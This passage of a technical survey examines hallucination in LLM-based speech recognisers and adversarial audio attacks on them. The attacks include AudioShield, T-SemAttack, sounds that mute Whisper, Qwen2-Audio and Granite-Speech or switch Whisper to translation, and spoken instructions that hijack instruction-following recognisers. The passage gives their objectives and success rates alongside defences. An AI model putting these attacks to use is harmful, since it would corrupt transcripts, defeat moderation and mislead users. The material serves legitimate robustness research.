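- **Unsupported repetition.** The model writes a sustained loop that the speaker did not say.
- **Mass deletion.** The model leaves out most of what the speaker said, or writes only the beginning of an instruction.

A translated phrase is wrong as a transcript even if it preserves the meaning. Whisper can also translate or repeat itself in a loop, but obeying an arbitrary spoken request requires the ability to follow instructions, and an attacker can exploit that ability.

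Kuang and colleagues tested Qwen3-ASR, Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and GLM-ASR-Nano on synthetic speech and on existing recordings of people mixing the two languages. They ran each model on a pool of candidates and kept 400 failures for each combination of model, type of speech and type of trigger. GLM-ASR-Nano has no documented way to receive text instructions, which left 22 combinations and 8,800 failures. Because the examples were selected for failure, the test sets cannot show how often such failures happen in normal use. Another language model identified the failures, and a human reviewer agreed with 373 of the 400 judgments sampled.

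### Dividing the uncertainty

A recording is compatible with many transcripts, and the recogniser has to narrow them down to one. The encoder does part of this work and the language model does the rest. Xie, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR*, attribute hallucination to a bad division of this work. Their team at the carmaker NIO measured how concentrated an encoder's vectors are:

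NSE = −(1 / log d) × Σ over i of sᵢ log sᵢ

NSE stands for normalised spectral entropy. Here d is the number of independent directions in which the vectors for a recording can vary, and sᵢ is direction i's share of the variation. NSE is 1 if the variation is spread evenly and close to 0 if a few directions dominate. A high value means the encoder has left more uncertainty for the language model. Two further measures use a linear model. One estimates how much information about speech sounds the linear model can extract from the vectors, and the other estimates how much information about meaning it can extract beyond what the sounds explain.

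Xie, Song and colleagues found that when FireRedASR's developers trained its encoder together with a language model, the encoder's vectors became more concentrated but carried less readable information about sounds and more about meaning. They believe the language model pulls the encoder towards linguistic shortcuts. If so, the language model's prior counts twice, because part of what reaches the decoder as acoustic evidence is already a guess about the sentence. Voxtral's encoder hardly changed during joint training. This avoids the drift but leaves the language model to distinguish sounds, which its training on text did not prepare it to do.

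Their alternative trains the parts in a different order:

1. The encoder learns to predict phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words, using CTC. Phonemes tie it to pronunciation before it can learn much about meaning.
2. The connector learns to link a frozen copy of this encoder to a frozen language model.
3. The connector and the language model train together while the encoder copy stays frozen. Meanwhile the original encoder continues its phoneme training, and the developers swap in a newer copy whenever its vectors have changed enough.
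4. All the parts train together.

The third stage is the main novelty. It lets the language model adapt to the encoder without being able to change it. The team compared hallucination rates with and without this stage:

| Test speech | New training | Same, without the third stage | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | FireRedASR-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 0.003% | 0.005% | 0.018% | 0.053% |
| Chinese dialects | 0.122% | 0.198% | 0.120% | 0.228% |
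| English | 0.007% | 0.014% | 0.014% | 0.014% |
| Mixed Chinese and English | 0.261% | 0.356% | 0.345% | 0.324% |

The third stage lowered the hallucination rate in every row. It also lowered ordinary error rates, for example from 11.5% to 10.4% on dialects. But the evidence about hallucination does not fully support the explanation based on it. A rate of 0.007% is one recording in about 14,000, so the English row may reflect a difference of a single recording. On dialects, the new system did no better than Qwen3-ASR, which was trained differently.

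The definition was also very strict, counting a transcript only if it was more than 50% longer than the reference and shared no words with it. "Perhaps we should just go and see what happens" would not qualify. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how often plausible inventions of normal length occur.

Training data can also teach a model to guess. When people talk over one another in a meeting, the reference transcript may contain words that nobody could make out from the recording. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing ASR and diarization in end-to-end LLMs for multi-talker speech recognition*, found that a language model trained on such material filled the overlaps with repeated words like "yes". Removing those words from the training transcripts did not stop it. They then excluded unusually hard tokens from the training objective, so that the model was no longer trained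 to produce words that could not be made out from the audio. The character error rate fell from 26.2% to 23.6% on one set of meetings and from 18.4% to 17.2% on another.

### Attention to text instead of audio

In *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the language model that produce invented words. They set each component's output to zero in turn and measured how much the probability of each invented word changed. Removing self-attention, which lets each position draw on the others, changed these probabilities more than removing the layers that process each position separately.

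That result alone does not show that attention causes hallucinations. Self-attention is the only way information from the audio or earlier words can reach the position where the model predicts the next word, so removing it should disturb correct words too. The attention weights are more informative. For correct words, text dominated in the early layers and audio became more important in the later ones. For invented words, text dominated in every layer and the audio received almost no weight.

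This differs from the Voxtral example, in which attention stayed on the audio but moved to the wrong part of it. The two findings are compatible because the Voxtral plot covers only one attention head, and a transcript can stop following the audio in more than one way.

Yan and colleagues redesigned the model to strengthen the audio's influence. Their system, AudioSLM, filters the audio vectors using the output of a CTC module and adds separate attention layers that use only the audio, much like those in Whisper's decoder. With a small language model of 135 million parameters and 100 hours of audiobooks as training data, the redesign cut the hallucination rate from 52.0% to 8.7%. Inserted words fell from 3.7% to 0.7% of the words spoken, while substitutions rose slightly, from 4.8% to 5.2%.

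Yan and colleagues define the hallucination rate as invented words divided by words spoken, and count invented words as a kind of insertion. By that definition, the rate could not exceed the total insertion rate of 3.7%, so the reported figures make more sense as shares of the inserted words.

This also affects their finding about model size. With language models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the hallucination rate rose to 10.6% and 12.8%, which they take as a sign that stronger priors cause more hallucination. WER fell over the same range, from 6.6% to 4.7%. If the rate is a share of insertions, it could have risen simply because the larger models made fewer insertions of other kinds.

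### Letting the audio break near-ties

Kuang and colleagues propose a remedy called likelihood-constrained acoustic reranking (LCAR), which leaves the model unchanged and intervenes only when the model chooses each token. Suppose a Mandarin speaker uses the English word "meeting" in a Chinese sentence. The model might give the Chinese word for "meeting" a probability of 48%, the English word 31% and "meet" 10%. Normal greedy decoding would output the Chinese word, translating the speech instead of transcribing it.

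LCAR first keeps every token whose log probability is within 0.60 nats (natural-log units) of the top token's. This means a token needs at least 54.9% (e^−0.60) of the top token's probability. The top token here has a probability of 48%, so the threshold is about 26%. LCAR therefore keeps the Chinese and English words for "meeting" and drops "meet".

The method then scores the remaining tokens by their fit to the audio. It averages the audio vectors into one vector, using the attention weights from the model's last four layers. This vector represents the part of the recording that the model is using at that step. The model's output layer turns it into a score for each token. If "meeting" scores higher than the Chinese word, LCAR outputs "meeting" and continues decoding from there.

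When Kuang and colleagues removed the 0.60-nat limit and used the audio score to choose from the whole vocabulary, Qwen3-ASR's WER on ordinary speech rose by more than 600 percentage points. With the limit, error rates on ordinary speech changed by less than 0.2 points in all four models. But the limit also prevents LCAR from correcting confident mistakes. It admits only tokens with at least 54.9% of the top token's probability, and no other token can reach that threshold once the top token's probability exceeds about 65%. LCAR also never overrides a decision to stop, so it can prevent a mass deletion only by changing an earlier word.

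Across the four models, LCAR removed between 38.8% and 57.1% of the failures according to the automatic detector, 3,997 in all. A comparison with the correct transcripts shows what replaced them:

| Result | Synthetic speech | Existing recordings | All 3,997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful transcript (at most 10% errors) | 51.5% | 17.3% | 28.8% |
| Ordinary recognition errors | 43.9% | 56.2% | 52.0% |
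| Still a hallucination | 4.6% | 26.5% | 19.1% |

Only about 13% of the original 8,800 failures became faithful transcripts. An ordinary error may still be better than a translated or missing sentence, but the much weaker result on existing recordings matters more for real use.

It is also unclear how much of LCAR's benefit comes from the audio score. LCAR removed 53.1% of a subset of Qwen3-ASR's failures. A rival method, which chose among the same near-tied tokens by comparing the language model's layers, removed 46.0% without an audio score. Much of the benefit may come from simply choosing a token other than the top one when the model is undecided.

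### Detecting hallucinations from attention

Another approach is to flag suspect transcripts for a person to check. Waldendorf and colleagues trained a simple classifier on attention patterns, which are available while the model is running and require no correct transcript. For each attention head they calculated four quantities:

- the share of attention that goes to the audio, out of the total for the audio and the words already written
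- the similarity between the attention to the audio at one step and at the next, which is high if the model is stuck in one place
- how widely the attention spreads over the audio
- how widely it spreads over the text

The classifier was trained on 40,000 recordings of parliamentary speeches in four languages and tested on others from the same source. The main measure combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of hallucinations found). A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.03 because about 3% of the transcripts contained a labelled hallucination. For Voxtral-3B, the classifier using the share of attention on the audio scored 0.67. The best baseline, which used the model's average uncertainty about each token, scored 0.44. At the chosen threshold, the Voxtral-3B classifier found 61% of the hallucinations, and 32% of its alarms were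 false. For Qwen2-Audio, the improvement over the baseline was smaller, from 0.49 to 0.58.

The classifiers' advantage did not carry over reliably to noisy telephone conversations. About 21% of Qwen2-Audio's transcripts of these calls contained a labelled hallucination, but the classifiers flagged between 67% and 79% of the transcripts. Simple uncertainty measures worked better for that model. For Voxtral-3B, a classifier using only 99 of the attention features scored 0.66 on parliamentary speeches, slightly worse than the larger versions. It outperformed them on the telephone calls, scoring 0.64, while average uncertainty scored 0.59. Classifiers trained on transcription were almost useless for speech translation, where they scored 0.15 and 0.08.

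The labels limit what such a classifier can learn. Waldendorf and colleagues labelled most of the data automatically, by adding WER to a score for changes in meaning and setting a high threshold. When checked against human judgments, 98% of the labels were correct, but they covered only 44% of the hallucinations. The missed cases probably include many short inventions in otherwise accurate transcripts, which are also the hardest for a reader to notice.

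## Altered audio and whether the language model can repair it

A language model can often supply a word that noise has masked. A perturbation is harder to repair because an attacker can make the audio strongly favour the wrong words. In the earlier example, the prior favoured "dinner is at eight" over "dinner is at Nate's" by 20 to 1. If a speaker says "eight" but a perturbation makes the encoder's output favour "Nate's" by 5 to 1, the combined odds are still 4 to 1 for "eight", so the language model repairs the damage. If the perturbed output favours "Nate's" by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are 50 to 1 for "Nate's", and the transcript is wrong.

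There is also an absolute limit, because the decoder receives the recording only through the encoder's vectors. If an altered recording x + δ produces the same vectors as some other recording z, then for every text y

P(y | Enc(x + δ), prompt) = P(y | Enc(z), prompt)

and no language model can tell the two recordings apart. Perturbations rarely achieve such an exact match. How much a language model can recover therefore depends on how much of the spoken words survives in the vectors and on how predictable those words are. Researchers have tried two attacks, AudioShield and T-SemAttack, on both LLM-based and conventional recognisers.

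### AudioShield

*Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes AudioShield, a system for protecting calls from mass transcription. Software on the caller's device alters the speech before sending it. The alteration is meant to stop an eavesdropper's recogniser from understanding the speech while keeping it intelligible to the listener. Because the speech is live and the caller doesn't know which recogniser the eavesdropper uses, AudioShield relies on a universal perturbation that transfers between models.

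Older universal perturbations add a sound to the waveform, and it has to be loud to work on many recordings. AudioShield instead passes speech through an autoencoder. The autoencoder's encoder E compresses a recording into a latent code, a compact numerical description, and its decoder D rebuilds audio from that code. AudioShield adds the same change δ to the latent code of every recording:

x′ = D(E(x) + δ)

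Jin and colleagues computed δ on DeepSpeech 2, a conventional CTC recogniser (f below). They looked for a change that would make it transcribe any speech as a chosen phrase t, such as "open the door":

minimise the average over x of Loss(f(D(E(x) + δ)), t), while every component of δ stays below a limit

A further term pulls δ towards the latent code of a synthetic voice speaking the phrase. Against other recognisers, the attack aims only to make the transcript wrong, whether or not the phrase appears. The further term made the attack transfer better, raising its success rate on the Chinese company iFlytek's commercial service from 55% to 80%.

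The attack counts as successful if the character error rate is at least 50%. On 2,000 short clips of read English, it succeeded 78% to 91% of the time against four commercial services. iFlytek's service transcribed "they have shown a great desire and attitude" as "all right so". Processing the speech added a delay of about 0.4 seconds.

Jin and colleagues also tested three open models. AudioShield succeeded on 77.2% of clips with Qwen-Audio, the predecessor of Qwen2-Audio, on 80.0% with MooER, an LLM-based recogniser from Moore Threads, and on 85.4% with Whisper-large-v3. The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether a large language model offers protection, because the two LLM-based models resisted AudioShield slightly better than Whisper did but resisted the older universal attacks less well. The right-hand columns below are recalculated from the published counts to include clips that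 Jin and colleagues left out.

| Attack | Qwen-Audio | MooER | Whisper | Qwen-Audio, all clips | MooER, all clips | Whisper, all clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neekhara and colleagues, 2019 | 45.1% | 39.5% | 24.4% | 47.3% | 76.4% | 30.2% |
| Zong and colleagues, 2021 | 70.4% | 63.6% | 66.5% | 71.0% | 90.4% | 66.5% |
| AdvDDoS, 2023 | 45.0% | 47.9% | 36.2% | 47.0% | 78.0% | 36.8% |
| AudioShield, 2025 | 77.2% | 80.0% | 85.4% | 78.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% |

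In the published figures, the 2019 attack and AdvDDoS were more successful against both LLM-based systems than against Whisper. Those figures exclude transcripts in which a short string repeated many times, which Jin and colleagues treated as recognition failures. But such transcripts are useless to an eavesdropper, and repetition is one of the known ways in which LLM-based recognisers fail. Counting them as successful attacks sharply widens the gap between MooER and Whisper. The exclusions removed 1,220 of MooER's 2,000 transcripts and 153 of Whisper's under the 2019 attack, and 366 and 23 under AudioShield.

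With all clips included, three of the four attacks did more damage to both LLM-based systems than to Whisper. The language model may not be the cause, because the three recognisers have different encoders, and MooER was trained on 80,000 hours of audio, compared with 680,000 for the original Whisper. A penalty on repeated tokens might also have prevented many of MooER's loops.

The choice of surrogate can also bias such a comparison. Xie and colleagues used one CTC recogniser to compute noise for live speech. The noise worked on another CTC recogniser but hardly affected Whisper-small. DeepSpeech 2 is also a CTC system, so an attack built on it may work better on some targets than on others for reasons unrelated to their language models.

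It is also unclear how many words a person could still make out in AudioShield's speech. In a listening survey, 49 participants gave it an average quality score of 2.91 out of 5, well above the older attacks' 1.16 to 1.56. Jin and colleagues also asked participants to write down what they heard, but published only the quality scores. Liao and colleagues, whose attack on Whisper also rebuilds the speech, did report that volunteers could still understand it. Without that result for AudioShield, a failed transcript may mean that the words were no longer in the audio and the language model had nothing to repair.

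### T-SemAttack

Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, describe an attack that needs neither a transcript nor a decoder. T-SemAttack, short for transferable semantic attack, changes a recording so that several speech encoders produce vectors far from their normal values:

minimise Σ over k of cos(fₖ(x), fₖ(x + δ)) + penalties for audible changes

The cosine similarity is 1 if the clean and altered vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The surrogate encoders fₖ are those of Whisper and HuBERT, S3Tokenizer, and a traditional hand-designed summary of the spectrum. A speech tokeniser converts speech into a sequence of discrete symbols, but Zhang and colleagues use the term more broadly for any front end that feeds a language model. They attack the vectors before any conversion to symbols, so the method also applies to recognisers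 that use continuous vectors.

Olivier and Raj's earlier attack on a single pretrained encoder mainly harmed recognisers fine-tuned from that encoder. Attacking several encoders at once favours changes to the audio that disturb all of them, and these are more likely to work on an encoder outside that set. It also takes longer. T-SemAttack needs about 22 seconds of computation per second of audio, so it can't alter live speech.

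These are the word error rates (WERs) on LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook recordings from which the test used a single speaker, and on Seed-TTS, which has many speakers:

| System | Decoder | Encoder used as surrogate? | LibriTTS, clean | LibriTTS, random noise | LibriTTS, attack | Seed-TTS English, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-large | CTC | Yes | 2.7% | 3.2% | 156.9% | 189.3% |
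| Whisper-large | Conventional | Yes | 2.1% | 2.2% | 111.4% | 125.9% |
| FireRedASR | Probably conventional | No | 2.0% | 2.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | LLM | No | 2.4% | 2.6% | 27.4% | 37.4% |
| Fun-ASR-Nano | LLM | No | 1.9% | 2.5% | 43.7% | 63.8% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | LLM | No | 2.2% | 2.7% | 63.6% | 103.9% |

The random noise was slightly louder than the perturbation, with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 15.2 dB against 16.3 dB on LibriTTS, but had little effect. Three commercial services, whose designs are not public, had error rates between 20% and 50% under attack.

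The language models often filled the damaged passages with fluent sentences on another subject. One speaker said "I am never more aware of a room's acoustics", then talked about enjoying a snack. Qwen3-ASR's transcript began "I remember we are going to coast beach in Lantau". "Coast" resembles the middle of "acoustics", so some of the sound may have survived and the language model may have built a different sentence around it. VibeVoice-ASR produced a series of remarks about whether something was going to be fun.

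Conventional decoders can do the same. Given a sentence about a woman roaming a park, Whisper output "have fun watching people?" three times. In a Portuguese example from Nafez and colleagues, the speaker said that a train had arrived ten minutes late. After their attack, Whisper output a subtitle credit and a message thanking the audience for watching. A CTC recogniser under the same kind of attack broke the Polish words "zbiory były obfite" ("the harvests were plentiful") into meaningless fragments.

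### Did the language model help?

Whisper and HuBERT had the highest error rates in the table, but the attacker had used their encoders to compute the perturbation. Comparing them with Qwen3-ASR therefore cannot separate the effect of the decoder from that of the attacker's access to the encoders.

FireRedASR is the only plausibly conventional recogniser whose encoder was not used as a surrogate. It comes in versions with and without a large language model, and Zhang and colleagues describe the one they tested as an attention-based encoder-decoder, which fits the version without one. Its error rate on LibriTTS was higher than Qwen3-ASR's and lower than those of the other two LLM-based systems. On Seed-TTS English, it was close to Fun-ASR-Nano's. One recogniser can't represent all conventional systems, but these comparisons give no evidence that an LLM decoder consistently repairs the damage.

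Qwen2-Audio had the largest rise in WER on LibriTTS, from 3.0% to 97.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a stronger language model can hardly recover the meaning once the front end has produced the wrong representation. But Qwen2-Audio has a Whisper-style encoder, and Whisper's encoder was among the surrogates, so the attack was unusually well matched to this target. Qwen3-ASR also passes its audio to a language model, but it has a different encoder, and its WER reached only 27.4%.

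The closest comparison between decoders is therefore Qwen2-Audio's 97.3% against Whisper's 111.4%. This small difference does not necessarily mean that Qwen2-Audio recovered more words, because Whisper may have inserted more text unsupported by the audio.

Zhang and colleagues also asked four audio-language models 100 questions about recordings. Another language model graded the answers, and the average score fell from 7.58 on clean audio to 5.48 under attack. Qwen2-Audio's score fell from 6.63 to 4.58, a smaller relative loss than in transcription, where it failed almost completely. Some questions may need only the gist of a recording, or sounds other than speech, so the answers don't show that the model recovered the words.

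### What happens inside the encoder

In HuBERT, the cosine similarity between clean and altered vectors fell from 0.88 at the input to 0.08 at the last layer. In Whisper it was still 0.85 at the last layer, yet the transcripts were almost entirely wrong. A small average change can evidently ruin a transcript if it affects the features the decoder depends on, so cosine similarity alone is a poor measure of how much of the speech survives.

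Changes in the discrete symbols can instead overstate the effect on recognition. Random noise with the same energy as the perturbation changed 56% of S3Tokenizer's symbols, although noise at a similar level hardly affected recognition. Many symbols may stand for similar sounds, and a recogniser can tolerate one replacing another. T-SemAttack changed nearly 100% of the symbols.

Two controls show that the shape of the perturbation matters far more than its energy. HuBERT's word error rate (WER) was 193% with the perturbation at full strength, compared with 10% for random noise of equal energy and 14% for the same perturbation shifted in time. At half strength, the perturbation still caused a WER of 59%.

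Zhang and colleagues then looked for a direction of change shared by the surrogates. In a test with 30 recordings, HuBERT's WER was 155% when the perturbation was restricted to one shared direction, 192% under the full attack, and 26% when the shared part was removed. This helps explain why one perturbation can disturb several encoders. It is weaker evidence about transfer to unfamiliar recognisers, because HuBERT helped to define the shared direction.

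Attacking the encoder can spoil a transcript, and it can also steer a model towards text the attacker has chosen. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a reusable perturbation that does the latter.

### Why AudioShield scored lower in the second study

Zhang and colleagues also ran AudioShield, which did much less damage than in the original study. Whisper's WER was 10.4% on LibriTTS and 42.8% on Seed-TTS English, compared with the 96.8% that Jin and colleagues had reported. These are all WERs, so the original study's use of a success rate can't explain the gap.

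The most likely cause is a weaker attack. Zhang and colleagues set the limit on the latent change to a fifth of the original value, to make the sound quality comparable with T-SemAttack's. Jin and colleagues had found that lowering the limit improved the sound but reduced the success rate, though they had not tested a limit this low.

The error rate also depends on the recordings. At the same weaker setting, Whisper's error rate was four times as high on Seed-TTS English as on LibriTTS. Jin and colleagues used a third collection, of clips lasting one to five seconds.

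The attempt to match sound quality only partly succeeded. Twenty volunteers rated four altered sentences from each attack on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Attack | Sound quality | Match with the spoken words | Similarity of the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioShield, weaker setting | 2.63 | 3.32 | 1.66 |
| T-SemAttack | 3.01 | 4.32 | 3.87 |

The 95% confidence intervals for sound quality overlap, but T-SemAttack preserved the words and the voice much better. Zhang and colleagues also report an SNR of about −2.4 dB for AudioShield. That figure is nearly meaningless because AudioShield builds a new waveform, so subtracting the original doesn't isolate added noise.

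AudioShield's results in this second study are still useful for comparing recognisers if Zhang and colleagues kept DeepSpeech 2 as its surrogate, since none of the recognisers tested would then have been used to craft the attack. On Seed-TTS English, Whisper had the lowest error rate of any open recogniser, at 42.8%, compared with 50.7% to 56.8% for the three LLM-based ones. Whisper also had the lowest rate on LibriTTS, although AudioShield had been most successful against it in the original study. On Chinese speech the order changed again, with Qwen3-ASR at 20.0%, Whisper at 28.1% and VibeVoice-ASR at 50.7%. The ranking of recognisers evidently depends on the strength of the attack, the recordings and the language.

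### Cleaning the audio first

A defender can try to remove the perturbation before the audio reaches the recogniser. Zhang and colleagues tested several such treatments with VibeVoice-ASR:

| Treatment | WER, random noise | WER, T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, a speech-cleaning network | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| DeepFilterNet3, another such network | 1.1% | 37.8% |
| Lowering and restoring the sampling rate | 5.3% | 55.8% |
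| Rebuilding from a mel spectrogram | 6.6% | 59.0% |
| Rounding the waveform's values | 3.0% | 73.4% |
| AudioPure, diffusion-based cleaning | 8.7% | 21.6% |

The speech-cleaning networks remove sounds that differ from speech. This works well on random noise, but it left much of the attack's effect in place. With Whisper, the WER was still 97% after Denoiser and 114% after DeepFilterNet3.

AudioPure worked best, but it still left a WER of 92% on the worst recording. It adds random noise to the recording, then reconstructs clean speech with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. The added noise can mask the perturbation's precise shape, and the reconstruction favours sounds that resemble ordinary speech. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that AudioPure's developers studied it on single-word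 commands and that a later system, WavePurifier, extended the approach to longer speech. AudioPure may therefore not be the best available method for whole sentences.

It is unclear how much AudioPure helped, because the error rate without it is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues name Seed-TTS English as the test set, on which VibeVoice-ASR's undefended error rate was 103.9%. But the results for the other attacks look much more like those on LibriTTS, where the undefended rate was 63.6%. AudioPure removed about four-fifths of the errors if the test set was Seed-TTS English, and about two-thirds if it was LibriTTS. The experiment also did not include perturbations computed with AudioPure in place, which are much harder to defend against.

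Nafez and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a conventional recogniser, Whisper-medium fine-tuned on Portuguese. Their attack raised its WER to 83.6%. A denoising network reduced this to 62.5% and a diffusion-based cleaner to 54.4%, but the diffusion cleaner also raised the WER on unaltered speech from 12.5% to 29.4%. As with VibeVoice-ASR, denoising helped only partly and diffusion helped more. Both treatments act before the encoder, so there is no obvious reason why they should work with only one kind of decoder.

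### Training a steadier encoder

Another approach is to train the encoder so that perturbations move its vectors less. *StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for random noise. Its tokeniser starts from Whisper-large-v3 and represents each short stretch of speech by 13 bits. Five parallel branches each propose all 13 bits, and a majority vote decides each bit separately.

Voting by bit tolerates more errors than voting on whole symbols. If three of the five branches each get a different bit wrong, most branches propose the wrong symbol, but every bit still has at least four correct votes. During training, a minority of the branches receive noisy audio and learn to agree with those that receive clean audio. Across several kinds of noise, an average of 10% of StableToken's symbols changed, compared with 26% for the best earlier tokeniser of the same type.

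This steadiness did not extend to T-SemAttack. Zhang and colleagues connected several tokenisers to SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, trained it on clean recordings and tested whether it could identify the intent of spoken commands. They also built a tokeniser, ROSETok, and trained it in two stages.

In the first stage, ROSETok receives speech with random noise and learns to reconstruct the clean recording. Its encoder also learns to match the vectors that a frozen Whisper encoder produces for the clean version:

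loss = 1 − cos(ROSETok's vectors for noisy speech, Whisper's vectors for clean speech)

This term targets the drift that T-SemAttack exploits. Requiring identical symbols would be stricter than necessary, since symbols can change without any loss of meaning. The first stage used 96,700 hours of English and Chinese speech. In the second stage, the developers fine-tuned the model on 2,000 recordings altered with T-SemAttack. The scores below are out of 100, and higher is better:

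| Tokeniser | Clean | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken, before the vote | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| StableToken, after the vote | 91.0 | 89.5 | 27.9 |
| ROSETok, first stage | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, both stages | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

The headline comparison, 77.9 against 35.0, favours ROSETok for two reasons. ROSETok's second training stage used the same attack as the test, while StableToken had no such training. The 35.0 also comes from vectors taken before StableToken's vote, so it doesn't measure the voting mechanism, although the score after the vote was even lower.

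The first-stage score of 62.4 is a fairer measure of protection against an unfamiliar attack, because ROSETok had been exposed only to random noise at that point. It is still far above StableToken's score. However, the attacker did not use ROSETok as a surrogate in either test. Identifying a command is also easier than transcribing every word, so these scores don't show how well a complete recogniser would work with ROSETok.

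*TransferBreaker*, the defence that Nafez and colleagues developed for conventional recognisers, has a similar aim. During fine-tuning, it penalises the distance between the private model's vectors for an attacked recording and the public model's vectors for the clean one:

penalty = (1/d) × ‖h_private(x + δ) − h_public(x)‖²

Here h is the encoder's output and d is the number of values in it. The training data also include recordings attacked through the public model and through both models together. Across three languages and four recognisers, the average WER fell from 92.6% to 27.8% under attacks computed on the public model, but rose from 16.4% to 18.9% on unaltered speech.

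Nafez and colleagues also tested attackers with more knowledge. One knew the training method and used it to train a surrogate model on other data. In Polish and Portuguese, this attack raised the defended models' average WER to 43.1%. When the attacker had full access to the defended model, WER was 55% to 61%. ROSETok has not been tested against equivalent attacks, and its score might worsen too.

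### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

To isolate the language model's effect, an experiment would have to pair several decoders with the same frozen encoder. The decoders could be a CTC layer, a transformer trained only on speech transcripts and a pretrained large language model. All would train on the same transcribed speech and be tested on the same altered recordings. The encoder would give each decoder identical vectors, so any differences in the transcripts would have to come from the decoder or its connector.

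The decoding rules would also need to match, including any limit on output length and any penalty for repetition. Scoring would include every transcript, even those that loop or are empty. The attacked speech would be compared with clean speech and with random noise of the same energy as the attack. Testing a range of attack strengths would show whether the language model helps only when the damage is mild. Some test sentences should contain words that are hard to guess from context. If the language model restored only predictable words, the improvement would probably come from its prior rather than from sounds that survived the attack.

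Song and colleagues connected different tokenisers to the same language model, Qwen2.5-3B. Granite-Speech is a convenient starting point for the opposite comparison, between decoders that share an encoder, because its frozen encoder is also a complete CTC recogniser. A researcher could pass one altered recording through the encoder and compare the CTC transcript with the language model's.

An attack on the encoder alone would miss weaknesses that the language model adds, so the experiment would also need perturbations computed separately through each complete recogniser, under the same limit on audible change.

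## Sounds that silence the model, change its task or prolong its output

Without garbling any speech, an attacker can change when a decoder that writes one token at a time stops, or which task a model with several tasks performs. Making the decoder stop immediately leaves an empty transcript, which could hide abusive speech from automatic moderation or, like AudioShield, keep a private call from being transcribed. A decoder that fails to stop wastes computing time.

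### Silencing Whisper

Whisper finishes a transcript by producing an end marker, a token that stands for no word. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a short sound a that, placed before any speech x, makes this marker the most probable first token:

maximise Π over x of P(first token = end marker | a followed by x)

The sound lasted 0.64 seconds, and its peak was at most 2% of the maximum amplitude, quieter than typical speech. The researchers computed one such sound for each of eight versions of Whisper and tested it on new audiobook recordings. The sounds silenced the model on between 97.8% of recordings (for Whisper-medium) and 99.7% (for the smallest English-only version). Random noise of the same length had no effect. Most of the recordings that still produced text were long, and their transcripts were missing many words.

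The sounds also worked on talks, television broadcasts and volunteers' recordings, silencing the model on at least 92% of them. They were less reliable when the task was translation. When Whisper-medium was translating into English, the sound silenced it on only 10.5% of French recordings and 50.7% of German ones, whereas the smallest multilingual version was silenced at least 94% of the time.

A sound computed for one size of Whisper had no effect on the other sizes. Raina and colleagues attribute this to the end marker having no pronunciation. Every model must link the word "zoo" to roughly the same sound, but each can link the end marker to a different one, and does. Computing one sound on four English-only versions at once helped only partly, silencing the smallest and largest but not the two in between.

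Adversarial training largely protected Whisper-small from a silencing sound in the tests by Liao and colleagues.

### Switching Whisper to translation

Whisper can transcribe speech or translate it into English. The software selects the task with a special token at the start of the decoder's input, and an attacker who controls only the audio cannot change that token. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) computed sounds that override it. For each recording, they used the translation that Whisper-medium produces in translation mode as the target text, and they optimised the sounds to make that text as probable as possible in transcription mode.

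Without the attack, none of the output for French speech was in English. A quiet 0.64-second sound raised the English share to 42.9%, and one of the same length with ten times the amplitude limit raised it to 62.4%. A 5.12-second sound raised it to 98.2%, but its amplitude was in effect unlimited, because the limit was twice what an ordinary audio file can hold.

Whisper either translated a whole recording or transcribed it as usual, and a stronger attacking sound made it translate more of them. The French translations were about as good as Whisper's normal ones. German, Russian and Korean speech also came out in English at least 95% of the time, but the translations were worse. Its output for 167 of the Russian recordings began with "however, it is clear that", a phrase that appeared only once without the attack. Whisper seems to have transcribed part of the attacking sound as if it were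 speech.

### Silencing Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, applied the same method to two systems with a large language model as the decoder. They computed the sounds on one set of audiobook recordings and tested them on another. The table gives the share of recordings silenced by sounds of four lengths, using greedy decoding and a beam search that kept five candidates:

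| Length of sound | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.6 seconds | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 seconds | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

The shortest sound did not mute either model, but it raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate (WER) from 6.6% to 22.1% with greedy decoding. A sound of the same length had been enough to mute Whisper-medium, even though its loudness was limited and the sounds in this table had no such limit. Loudness mattered little for the longer sounds. When Ma and colleagues limited the amplitude to 2% of the maximum, 3.2 seconds of sound still silenced Qwen2-Audio on 98.3% of recordings, and at 0.5% it did so on 97.2%.

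Any protection seen in the two LLM-based systems could come from their size rather than from the language model. They are about nine times as large as Whisper-medium, and within the Whisper family, shortening the sound weakened the attack most on the larger models. The most useful comparison would be between Qwen2-Audio and Whisper-large-v3, the source of its encoder, but neither study tried to mute Whisper-large-v3.

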